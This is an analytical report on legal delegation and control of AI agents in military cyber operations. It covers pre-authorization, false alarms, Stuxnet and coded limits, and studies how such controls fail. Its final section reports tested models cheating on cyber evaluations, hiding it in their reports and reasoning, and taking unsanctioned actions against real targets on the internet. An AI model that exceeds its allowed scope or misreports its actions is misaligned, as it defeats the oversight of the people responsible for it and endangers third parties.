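The officer reading matters most when the approval is broad. If the Secretary had approved action against any server the group uses, in any country, as long as the expected harm to others was low, deleting the software from the hospital's machine might qualify. Somebody would still have to decide that it did. On the officer reading, that decision uses power that the President gave to the Secretary and the Secretary passed to a commander, so a person in that line of delegation has to make it.

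Congress set general rules for presidential delegation in 1951, in section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code. The President may empower the head of a department or agency, or another official whose appointment needs the Senate's consent, to perform "any function which is vested in the President by law". The Secretary of Defense qualifies, but an AI agent does not because nobody can appoint it to an office. The President must make the grant in writing and publish it in the Federal Register. The President may limit the grant or revoke it at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does.

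Section 301 covers the President's own grant of authority, but not what the official who receives it may pass on. It would therefore stop a President from empowering an AI agent directly, but would not clearly stop a commander from letting one choose among servers.

Section 301 may not govern these operations, because it requires publication and NSPM-13 is secret. Either the President ignored that requirement or, much more likely, the executive branch relies on another source of power. Section 302 leaves room for one. Congress said there that it was not limiting "any existing or inherent right of the President to delegate", according to the U.S. Code's *Scope of delegation of functions* (2024), and that an official needs no express authorization where the law would presume that he acted at the President's direction. That presumption fits the military well. An opinion excerpted in Justia's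 *The President as Commander of the Armed Forces* calls the Secretary of War the President's "regularly constituted organ" for administering the military establishment.

Section 302 also excludes functions whose own statute names the official to whom the President may delegate them. The 2022 provision on campaigns of cyber attack names the Secretary of Defense, so even an operation that rests on that statute probably would not depend on section 301.

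During the Clinton administration, Congress considered restricting the President's ability to place American forces under United Nations commanders. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, replied that the Constitution lets only the President choose "the particular personnel who are to exercise tactical and operational control", as Prakash recounts in the *Yale Law Journal*. If that is right, Congress could not use section 301 to restrict who runs a cyber operation.

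The law review article *Congress's Power over Military Offices* disputes this, calling the scholarly consensus in the President's favor mistaken. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that the Constitution does not define the commander in chief's powers exactly or explain how far Congress may influence their use. Section 301 is therefore a weak basis for the officer reading when applied to AI agents. The Clinton-era opinion does little to help the other side, because "personnel" are people and its writers were considering foreign generals, not software.

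The leading case on whether an official may pass on delegated power is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Congress had told the commission to determine which parts of their networks local telephone companies must share with competitors. The commission left some of those determinations to state regulators, and the court struck the arrangement down. It held that an official may pass power to a "subordinate federal officer or agency" unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may pass it to an outside party only if there is affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2021) gives the example of an Attorney General, who may ordinarily hand a decision to a deputy but not to somebody outside the Justice Department.

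An agent that the Army owns and runs is neither a subordinate officer nor an outsider in the way a state regulator is, even if a private company supplied the model. The court's reasons are more useful than these categories, but they support different conclusions. The court reasoned that when an agency passes power to its own subordinate, responsibility clearly stays with the agency. Responsibility for the Army's own software presumably stays with the Army as well, which makes the agent look harmless. But the court also worried that outsiders would pursue goals inconsistent with the agency's. An agent that shuts down a hospital's machine to finish its task has departed from what the Secretary wanted, even though it was pursuing the goal people gave it.

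The D.C. Circuit also said that an agency may let outsiders gather facts or offer advice, provided that it makes the final decision. By that reasoning, an AI agent could find the traffickers' software on the hospital's machine and report it, leaving an officer to decide what to do. The court rejected the commission's argument that the state regulators were only finding facts, because they were defining markets and applying a general standard to particular circumstances, with federal oversight that was "neither timely nor assured". An agent that applies a phrase like "any server the group uses" to a machine it has just discovered is doing something similar, and oversight of an agent with no link home would be worse. The court also ruled out merely rubber-stamping somebody else's choice, which is arguably what a supervisor would be doing with only ten seconds to accept the agent's proposed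 target.

The same opinion offers some support for the tool reading. It accepted an earlier case in which a federal board that certified actuaries let applicants pass a private society's exam instead of the board's own. Because the board had supervised that process "in every respect", it had created a shortcut without giving up its power to decide. A commander who wrote narrow criteria, tested the agent against them and watched it work could say the same of the agent's selections. Stephenson, who was clerking for the opinion's author when the case came up, thinks the framework may not sort cases quite as neatly as the opinion suggests.

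The telephone case is of limited use here because it concerns decisions that Congress gave to a civilian agency, and companies with money at stake could sue. The foreign hospital would probably struggle to get an American court to review a secret military operation. Pentagon lawyers might find the case's reasoning persuasive, but a court is unlikely to enforce it against them.

Some scholars of national security law already describe the use of autonomous systems as delegation. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a law review article, anticipates that the President may delegate decisions to AI systems, and discusses this alongside grants to people, such as Eisenhower's delegation of nuclear launch authority to seven military officials. It warns that anyone acting for another may fail to carry out the principal's intent. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues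 in UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* (2024) that states should check whether autonomous systems that could start a war comply with their domestic laws on delegating decisions to use force. Disabling one server is a much smaller decision than starting a war, and treating something as delegation does not make it unlawful, so these arguments support asking who holds the power more than they support a ban.

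The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, has the most direct official wording on this question. It defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised". An AI agent is not an individual in any ordinary legal sense, so it cannot be part of that chain. If choosing the hospital's machine is an exercise of authority, an individual has to do it.

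The whole dispute is over that "if", and the definition doesn't resolve it. A lawyer who favors the tool reading can accept every word of the definition and still say that authority passed from the Secretary to the commander, both individuals, and that the commander used a machine. The definition also applies only for the purposes of the memorandum. Its one operational use there is in the President's order to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. A President who thought that no machine could ever select a target would have little reason to order an update in those terms. Still, the definition makes it harder to argue that an agent can receive delegated power in its own right.

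### Wording that would settle each dispute

For the hospital as first described, the named-target reading, the officer reading and the narrow version of the tool reading all exclude action against its machine. Only the broad version of the tool reading, under which the goal overrides the listed limits, would cover it. If the Secretary instead approves a class of targets, the named-target reading allows an agent to act against any machine that fits the class and meets the other conditions, while the officer reading still requires a person to confirm that the machine fits.

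Drafters could settle these disputes in a few sentences. The wording in the table is invented.

| Dispute | Wording that would cover the agent's choice | Wording that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Does approving the agent approve what it does? | "This approval covers any action the agent takes to achieve the objective." | "This approval covers the agent's actions only within the listed targets, effects, places and dates." |
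| Is a newly found machine covered? | "The target is any server the group uses, wherever located." | "The target is the server at the listed address and no other system." |
| May an agent make the selection? | "The agent may select targets that meet this description." | "Only the commander may add a target, and may not assign this power to software." |

The sentences in the middle column would leave some limits in place. If the approval kept its condition about medical systems, "wherever located" would let the agent enter the third country but not shut down the hospital's machine. A drafter who wanted the agent to remove the traffickers' software from that machine would have to say whether touching a medical system counts as affecting it.

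Drafters can control precisely who receives delegated power, as public delegations show. Under a 1962 law on refugee assistance, an official may pass most functions to "any of his subordinates" if the President so specifies, but may not pass on one waiver power (the U.S. Code's *Delegation of powers*). In a 1951 order, President Truman let the Secretary of the Interior redelegate certain functions only to the Deputy Secretary. An executive order that took effect in October 2004, which Justia reproduces, let the Secretary of Defense reassign some functions only to civilian officers whom the Senate had confirmed, and barred him from reassigning others. The drafters had no reason to mention software. An order today that allowed redelegation to "subordinates" would probably mean human subordinates, but that might be disputed in a command that gives its AI agents work roles and job qualification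 records.

The classified texts may already contain wording of this kind. NSPM-13 or a later revision might reserve the choice of targets for holders of named positions, which would exclude an agent without mentioning AI. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex by early September 2026, which could specify whether selecting a target counts as exercising authority. Execute orders and rules of engagement could answer the question for a single operation. The President's grants of authority vary by mission, so an agent allowed to choose among servers in one operation might have to stop and ask for approval in the next.

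## Responses authorized before an attack happens

The Secretary of Defense can approve a response before anyone knows when an attack will come or which computers it will come from. This pre-authorization saves the time needed to request approval, which matters if the attack lasts only minutes. But the Secretary commits to a response without seeing the facts of the attack, so another person or a machine must later determine whether those facts match the ones the Secretary had in mind.

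### The parts of a pre-authorization

In a hypothetical case, a foreign group keeps breaking into the computers that schedule military cargo flights, and the Secretary approves a response to the next attempt.

| Part | What the Secretary approves | Where a person remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The group's known software starts deleting flight schedules | People write the condition, and software can detect it |
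| Evidence required | Two separate sensors identify the foreign server sending the commands | People set the standard, and an analyst or software decides whether the evidence meets it |
| Permitted response | Cut that server's connection to the internet | People choose and test the method, and an operator or software uses it |
| Ceiling on effects | One server, for at most six hours, with no effect on hospitals or utilities | People set the limit, and an analyst or software checks the facts against it |
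| Expiry | Thirty days | The Secretary decides whether to renew |
| Power to revoke | The Secretary or Cyber Command's commander may cancel at any time | Only a person can cancel |

People make all of these choices in advance, but the trigger, the evidence and the ceiling require judgment again during the attack. An analyst might notice something the conditions left out, such as a maintenance team clearing old schedules. If software applies every condition, nobody reviews the facts before the response begins.

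The Secretary's power to cancel the permission doesn't make up for that at machine speed. Canceling it prevents later responses but cannot call back one that took four seconds. Only limits built into the software could restrain a response that fast once it had started.

### Section 1642 and the finding it requires

In August 2018, Congress adopted the best-known public pre-authorization for cyber operations, section 1642 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*. It covers attacks by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The Senate had proposed it for Russia alone, and House and Senate negotiators added the other three states. In their report on the act, the negotiators complained of the administration's "passivity" toward Russian information operations and thought it would encourage more aggression.

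Under the section, the National Command Authority must first find that one of the four countries is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. Attempts to influence elections count as attacks. *The Law of Military Cyber Operations and the New NDAA* (Chesney, 2018) reads "National Command Authority" as the President together with the Secretary of Defense. After making the finding, the Authority may authorize the Secretary, acting through Cyber Command's commander, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks.

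Chesney described the section as a very narrow authorization for the use of military force. He thought it might matter politically but arguably added nothing in law, because the executive branch takes such a narrow view of when it needs Congress's permission.

Section 1642 specifies what triggers a response and what kind of response is allowed, but limits that response only loosely, through the word "proportional". It sets no standard of evidence and no expiry date. The section gives Congress's consent in advance, but it doesn't let anyone respond automatically. People must first find that a government is conducting a campaign of attacks, and then decide whether to authorize a response, which the word "may" makes optional. A sensor alarm could contribute to the finding but could hardly replace it, because somebody has to connect a campaign's many incidents with one another and with a government.

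The 2022 provision on campaigns of cyber attack applies more broadly because it covers any foreign power, and the President alone makes the determination. Its text in the U.S. Code also drops the word "proportional" and instead ties the operations to section 394.

Once the President authorizes action under either provision, the Secretary could presumably write narrower pre-authorizations for commanders that include the details Congress left out. The public does not know whether any Secretary has done so. Chesney expected outsiders to rarely learn of operations under section 1642, since the required reports go to Congress.

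### When commanders cannot wait for Washington

American forces have long had permission to defend themselves. Under the public part of the military's standing rules of engagement, a commander may respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent without asking headquarters first, provided the response is necessary and proportionate. This works fairly well for a ship or a patrol, because the commander can see much of what is happening. Network traffic offers less context, and a scan of a military network could come from a spy, a criminal or a university researcher. The public rules also don't establish that self-defense would cover breaking into a foreign server. In 2012, PPD-20 let the Secretary of Defense decide such cases in an emergency.

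President Eisenhower went much further with nuclear weapons. In February 1955 a panel of outside experts led by James Killian, the president of MIT, recommended giving the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" against Soviet bombers. The panel argued that there might not be time to get permission after radar detected an attack. Eisenhower signed an authorization in April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defense, told a magazine in 1957 that he could use any weapon if a hostile aircraft entered the system. He expected to be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off".

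Eisenhower later extended the idea to other kinds of attack. By late 1959 he had approved instructions for senior commanders (National Security Archive, *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*, 1998). A commander could act only when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president", in the words of a 1959 memo quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The triggers included a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad (Burr, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, 2001). The permission lasted only until the commander could communicate with the President or a successor.

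Eisenhower revised the drafts himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted the Deputy Secretary of Defense to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text. He relied on a handful of officers to understand what he meant, which the wording alone could not guarantee. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks overseas, so a commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

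The rules on evidence are the most useful part of Eisenhower's instructions for thinking about AI agents. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a heavily censored copy of one commander's orders, required him to use "all means available" to determine whether an attack had occurred. He could assume that one had only after establishing that communications were impossible. Lost communications counted as evidence of an attack only because commanders normally had working links to Washington. An agent inside an air-gapped network may never have a link. If its instructions copied Eisenhower's, the condition about lost communications would be true from the start and the permission would never expire.

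In 1958 the Pentagon withdrew Partridge's permission to discuss the nuclear arrangements in public, but he disregarded the message because its wording left him unsure whether it applied to his command. That order concerned only publicity, but a vague order to stop an operation could fail in the same way. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, top defense officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons and did not realize how far the war plans depended on nuclear ones. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research the National Security Archive published, thinks the wide deployment of these nuclear weapons and the advance permissions could have led to their inadvertent use in a crisis.

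### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is an Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Some of its work is automatic because its crews have so little time. Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that during the invasion of Iraq one American battery had 60 seconds to decide whether a fast-moving dot was an incoming missile or a friendly bomber, and that it opened fire on a British Tornado.

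Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles in that war, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down two allied fighters, the Tornado and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked another American fighter, and its pilot bombed the radar.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had run almost automatically and that their crews "were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking allied aircraft. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger role in choosing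 targets. That judgment comes from a public summary because the full report is classified.

A crew that has a minute to decide, has been trained to trust the software and has no other source of information will usually accept what the screen shows, so a soldier's presence could add very little. Many pre-authorized cyber responses would leave even less time to decide.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that the military later barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic. The military did use its power to revoke delegated authority, but only after the deaths.

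### Why most alarms can be false

The Board said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But Iraq launched only a few missiles, and its aircraft never counterattacked. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that with Iraq's air force on the ground there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". Any aircraft that a battery classified as hostile was almost certainly friendly, however good the equipment was.

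The base rate, meaning the share of examined events that are real attacks, has the same effect on network alarms. Suppose a hypothetical detector examines 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are attacks. It catches 99 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the ordinary events.

Suppose 10 of every million events are attacks, and a detector catches 99 percent of attacks but also flags 0.1 percent of ordinary events. On average, it would raise about 1,010 alarms per million events, about 1,000 false and 9.9 real. Even with a detector this accurate, if every alarm triggered a response, about 99 percent of the responses would be to ordinary events.

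A second check can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. An independent check with the detector's error rates would pass, on average, 9.8 of the real attacks and only one of the false alarms. If the check uses the same sensor or the same faulty list of suspicious addresses, it may repeat the detector's mistakes. The table compares these cases with a severe campaign in which 10,000 of the million events are attacks.

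| Illustrative case | Real attacks that trigger a response | False alarms that trigger a response | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Detector and an independent check | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Detector and a check that repeats half of its false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |
| Detector alone during a severe campaign | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Whether the two software checks are independent also determines whether a person can keep up with the alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, 1,010 alarms take 84 hours of work and 11 take less than one. Two independent checks could therefore leave a person time to approve every response.

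The last row gives a practical reason for requiring a finding like the one in section 1642. Once officials have established that a large campaign is under way, an alarm is much more likely to be real. The same automatic permission would be reckless in a month with few attacks. A drafter could make the permission take effect only after such a finding and lapse when the campaign ends, though someone would have to determine that it had ended.

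The calculation leaves out how much harm each mistake does. According to the MIT slides, failing to fire a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. Given those estimates, a commander might reasonably accept many false alarms. A response to a network intrusion rarely saves thousands of lives, so the same tolerance is much harder to justify.

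### An attack with a false origin

A correct alarm can still lead to a response against the wrong party. If attackers control their software through a hijacked computer at a foreign university, the sensors will correctly detect the attack and identify the address the commands come from, but a response that cuts off that address would hit the university.

In August 2014, after interviews with Edward Snowden, *Wired* magazine reported on MonsterMind, a National Security Agency program that would look for traffic patterns indicating a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014) quotes the magazine as saying that similar programs had existed for decades, but that MonsterMind was new because it would "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". SecurityWeek reported that this troubled Snowden because attackers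 often route their work through innocent third countries. Popular Science's *Edward Snowden Reveals NSA's MonsterMind Program* called faking an attack's origin relatively simple.

The evidence for MonsterMind is thin. *Wired* had reviewed some leaked documents, but much of the public description rests on Snowden's account. SecurityWeek reported that the NSA was developing the tool, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that it had planned one. Neither article established whether the software ever counterattacked or what approval it would have needed. The reporting is better evidence of a tool someone considered building than of a working precedent.

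The calculation above treats errors as accidents, so it doesn't account for faked origins. Suppose that half of the real attackers work through hijacked machines. After two independent checks, about 11 alarms remain and 9.8 of them are real, but only 4.9 point to the attackers' own equipment, so fewer than half of the responses would reach the right party. A hostile government that learned what triggers a response could also stage attacks that appear to come from a rival or an American ally until the United States responded. A second sensor wouldn't help if both sensors read the same forged address.

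The second check therefore has to establish who controls the machine, which usually takes other evidence, such as intelligence about the group or traces of its earlier operations. The Congressional Research Service listed 30 cyberattack campaigns that the federal government had attributed to people acting for other states, but those attributions came from investigations. A pre-authorization that demands the same confidence may not produce a response within seconds. For a known group, the investigation could come first, and the alarm would only have to match the attack to a server that analysts had already studied. Even then, the group might have given up the server, and an innocent customer might have rented it.

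### Project Griffin and the Army's own network

Project Griffin, the Army's plan to automate responses on its own network, grew out of an exercise that asked technology companies how to answer thousands of autonomous attacks at once. The Army received more than 100 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in October 2026 for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

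The companies are to develop a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, when suspicious activity meets "specified thresholds", IRON would analyze the context and issue a command through security tools the Army already runs. It might cut an infected computer off from the network or block malicious traffic. The commands cover seven functions for now, from temporary firewall blocks to patching weaknesses, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026). Administrators would set and adjust the confidence thresholds for different levels of response, and could stop or undo the software's actions.

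A confidence threshold sets both when an automatic response begins and how much evidence it requires. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The right threshold also depends on how common attacks are, so one that the Army tuned in an exercise full of attacks would trigger far too many mistaken responses on an ordinary day. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said that its monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA. Without the false-alarm rate, that figure doesn't show how often an automatic response would be justified.

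The Army has not settled which actions the agents may take alone. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that in August Pugh described them as responding with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged unresolved policy and legal questions. In October he told an audience that the first awards would cover the "take action" part of the project. The response would be autonomous "within prescribed parameters of a human operator, or even in conjunction with that", MeriTalk reported. That could mean that an operator approves each action or that the agents act within limits written months earlier. General Eubank of Army Cyber Command asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let the agent act.

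The pressure to authorize responses in advance comes from the speed of attacks. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber forces, said that AI agents compress work that once took months or years into "minutes and seconds", according to ExecutiveGov. He was talking about defense, and his argument is fairly strong for the Army's own network. If IRON isolates a healthy computer by mistake, the disruption falls on the Army, and an administrator can reconnect the machine. The department can also disconnect an infected machine without identifying the attacker or getting a foreign government's consent.

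Mistakes on the defender's own network can still be serious. A thousand false alarms could lead the software to disconnect a thousand computers, perhaps including the ones that schedule cargo flights. An attacker who understood the software's thresholds could provoke it into shutting down a healthy part of the network. According to DefenseScoop, Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, also worried that badly secured agents would give adversaries something new to attack.

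A response on somebody else's network needs a different approval from one on the Army's own. Blocking a server's traffic at the Army's network boundary leaves the server working for everyone else, while disabling it affects the owner and any other customers, possibly in a country that has no part in the dispute. The legal basis, the delegation from the President and the collateral effects estimate are all relevant to a decision to disable it. Permission for IRON to block an address would therefore not allow an agent to attack the machine behind it, even if the same alarm prompted both actions.

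ECHOTRIBBLE falls on the other side of that line because its agents would act on preset triggers in an adversary's network. No public document connects the two projects. If a commander connected them, IRON could block the traffic at once and pass the alarm to an analyst, who would check who controls the server before anyone launched an agent against it.

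## Limits built into the software

Nobody has time to cancel a response that finishes in four seconds, so people have to set its limits before it starts. In the cargo-flight case, the Secretary allowed the military to disconnect one server for at most six hours, without affecting hospitals or utilities. Engineers could hold an AI agent to those terms by writing a fixed condition in ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. They could also instruct the agent's model in words, use controls outside the agent to restrict what it can reach, or give a person a way to stop it.

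| Kind of limit | In the cargo-flight case | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed condition in code | The disconnecting tool runs only if the address matches the approved one and the thirty days have not passed | The tool never runs against another address or after the expiry date | That the attackers still use that address, or that the agent has no other way to disable a machine |
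| Instruction in words | The model receives the sentence "Do not affect hospitals or utilities" | Nothing, though it can guide the model in situations nobody foresaw | That the model will follow it every time |
| External restriction | A gateway on the American side passes traffic only to the approved address | If the gateway works, the agent's traffic goes nowhere else | What the agent does at that address, or what a copy does from inside a foreign network |
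| A person's power to stop it | An operator can cut the agent's access | An end to any work that needs that access | That the operator notices in time, or that the order reaches every copy |

Engineers could implement "no effect on hospitals" as a list of blocked addresses that the software checks every time, or as a sentence given to the model with its task. The written approval may not specify which they chose, and a lawyer who reads only the concept of operations would see the same wording in either case.

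### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged equipment in Iran's nuclear program, relied on fixed conditions and contained no AI. It became public in 2010, and press accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The 2011 *Stuxnet dossier*, from the security company Symantec, explains that it attacked programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Engineers often program these controllers from computers with no internet connection, so the developers put everything the sabotage required into the malware and let it spread until it found the right machine. The agents that the Army wants for air-gapped systems would work under much the same conditions.

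Stuxnet altered a controller only after checking that it belonged to a specific industrial system. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* found that the program also had a stop date, June 24, 2012, after which it no longer infected USB sticks. A researcher at the security company Kaspersky told Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, "The authors decided that this was the end date of the mission."

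The limits on spreading did not keep Stuxnet near its target. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. Symantec traced 12,000 infections in recovered samples to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Those 12,000 infections spanned 1,800 computer domains, and Symantec concluded that the program had escaped through the organizations' partners.

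The cap limited infections from each USB stick, not the total number of infections. If every infected computer passed the program to three others, the tenth round alone would reach 59,049 machines. The cap also did not limit spread across local networks. The stop date came three years after the first known infection and two years after the program's discovery, and it did not remove copies from computers that already had them. The stop date probably also depended on each computer's clock. Symantec warned that the infection times it recovered could be wrong because they, too, came from computer clocks.

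The target check worked much better. The program found nothing to sabotage on other machines, and no physical damage outside the intended target has come to light. Owners still had to clean their infected computers, and Symantec called these infections collateral damage.

NotPetya shows what can happen without such a check. The American and British governments concluded that the Russian military released it against Ukraine in June 2017. Like Stuxnet, it spread by itself, but it destroyed data on the ordinary office computers it reached, including those of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at billions of dollars. Both programs spread beyond their intended targets, but Stuxnet did less harm, mainly because it tested its surroundings before doing damage. A drafter who can secure only one fixed condition should therefore choose one that restricts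 when the program can do damage, over a cap on copies or an expiry date.

Writing such an exact check requires detailed knowledge of the target. Symantec speculated that the attackers first needed the plant's design documents and a test copy of its equipment, and that the work might have taken five to ten core developers six months. Part of an AI agent's appeal is that it can work without this preparation, but then nobody knows enough beforehand to write the check. The target condition in effect becomes an instruction in words, such as "the server that the group uses," which is easier to write than a list of equipment but leaves the model to decide which machine fits.

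Stuxnet was also limited to what its developers had programmed. The Army's slides for ECHOTRIBBLE describe software that builds versions of itself for other devices, and each new version would need the same checks. Engineers could put the check inside the disabling tool, so that the tool will not run against any other machine. But an agent with an administrator's password might not need the tool, because it could shut the machine down with an ordinary command.

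### Rules that call for judgment

Some limits depend on facts that a program can look up, such as a date or an address, but others require somebody to weigh one thing against another. In armed conflict, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. The two have no common unit. The advantage depends on the commander's wider plan, which an agent inside a foreign server may have no information about, and much of the harm happens outside the network. For example, a hospital's computer may look the same whether its staff can switch to paper for a day or cannot work without it.

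Many cyber operations fall short of an attack in this legal sense, but the collateral effects estimate raises a similar problem. Suppose an approval allows effects up to "medium", and the planners define medium as fewer than 50 affected machines. An agent could then disable a hospital's only laboratory server but not 60 idle machines in a warehouse. The planners could add a rule about medical systems, but the agent would have to recognize one, and further rules would cover only the cases that somebody had anticipated, which might not include a water utility or a court.

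People have had some success turning legal rules into code in other fields. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Marek Sergot and Robert Kowalski, who expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986 and so showed that code can handle rules with exceptions. France's public finance administration has since coded parts of its tax law. But most of this work is still at the pilot stage, and it concentrates on rules such as benefit eligibility and tax calculation. Those rules suit code because a legislature has already chosen the categories. They also depend on facts that are usually on record, such as a birthplace or an income, whereas nobody has a record of how much harm a foreign server's failure would cause.

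Code is more useful for forbidding an action than for permitting one. A rule that stops the agent if more than 50 machines would lose service can prevent some disasters, even though 50 is an arbitrary number. It becomes dangerous if the agent treats 49 machines as proof that the harm is acceptable. A drafter can reduce that danger by using the limit only to stop the agent and having a person judge whether the harm is acceptable.

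### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system that would apply legal limits while an agent works. They write mostly about companies and civilian government, with some pages on defense. Software they call a "legal interlock" would check each action against written instruments before it takes place. The interlock could allow the action, deny it, refer it to a named person, or forward it to a central system that holds facts the interlock lacks.

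An instrument contains ordinary legal language and may pair it with a coded clause, which does not have to express the full meaning of that language. In one example, the text requires an agent that buys movie tickets to act "as a good agent", and the code requires it to call home five times a day for instructions and to buy nothing if nobody answers. Blycha and colleagues argue that this design avoids the usual objection that nobody can write reasonableness as code, because the code only has to specify some conduct connected with the standard.

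This is a sensible way to draft, but it does not solve the problem of proportionality. Unless the drafter provides otherwise, the coded clause alone determines what the agent may do at the time, and a person or a court applies the ordinary language later. An agent that satisfied every coded clause could shut down the hospital's laboratory server before anyone asked whether the harm was excessive. The drafter can have a person, an AI model or both apply the ordinary language before the agent acts. A person needs time and a link to the agent. Relying on a model brings back the weakness of worded instructions, but the design contains this risk fairly well because the model's assessment cannot turn a coded refusal into permission. The proposal itself leaves judgments of proportionality, and of who or what is a military target, to the commander and the legal officer.

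Its treatment of lost communications is more useful. A planner would write an ordinary operation order and add coded clauses, and the system would record which officer approved it. In a fictional exercise, a rescue drone flies through mountains where its link is likely to drop. A chip inside the drone checks every maneuver against four clauses, with or without the link. An order to cancel the mission cannot reach the drone while the link is down, but the drone's authority still expires at limits set in the plan. Until then, the drone keeps only the authority it already had, whereas under Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, lost communications could give a commander authority he did not otherwise have.

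Unlike the drone, an agent that copies itself onto an enemy's laptop does not carry a chip with it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a software agent has no equivalent restraint once its operator moves it to infrastructure outside the system, and tools like ECHOTRIBBLE are meant to move onto other people's machines. The proposal also relies on other organizations refusing to deal with unregistered agents, but the target of a cyberattack has not agreed to deal with the agent. Finally, the system depends on agents sending records home, while the Army wants its agents to transmit as little as possible.

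There are no test results for the architecture yet. A supercomputing facility is running simulations to compare the harm agents cause with and without it, and the claims that it prevents certain failures "by construction" still need a formal specification. For now, it offers a good list of limits to encode, including places, dates, numbers of copies and the point at which authority lapses. It has not shown that anyone can encode the judgments Pentagon lawyers make about a target.

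### Instructions in the 2026 tests

The UK AI Security Institute has looked for cheating in its cyber evaluations. It defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope, or that the rules expressly forbid, as a shortcut to the goal. Every model it tested for this behavior attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. If Army Cyber Command's daily check-ins rely on what its agents report, they could miss the most important actions, those that are out of scope or forbidden.

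In July 2026, the AI Security Institute was comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated practice ranges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of the runs, about 8 percent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The Institute counted 19 instances, some aimed at real people and organizations, according to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. The attempts failed, and the Institute knew of no real-world harm.

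The wording of the task may have contributed. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The agents also had internet access, partly to download tools, but the instructions did not specify how they could use it. The Institute listed this omission as a possible cause. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to download tools was not permission to target strangers. An approval for a military operation could contain a similar gap, especially if its drafters are used to writing for people who share their assumptions.

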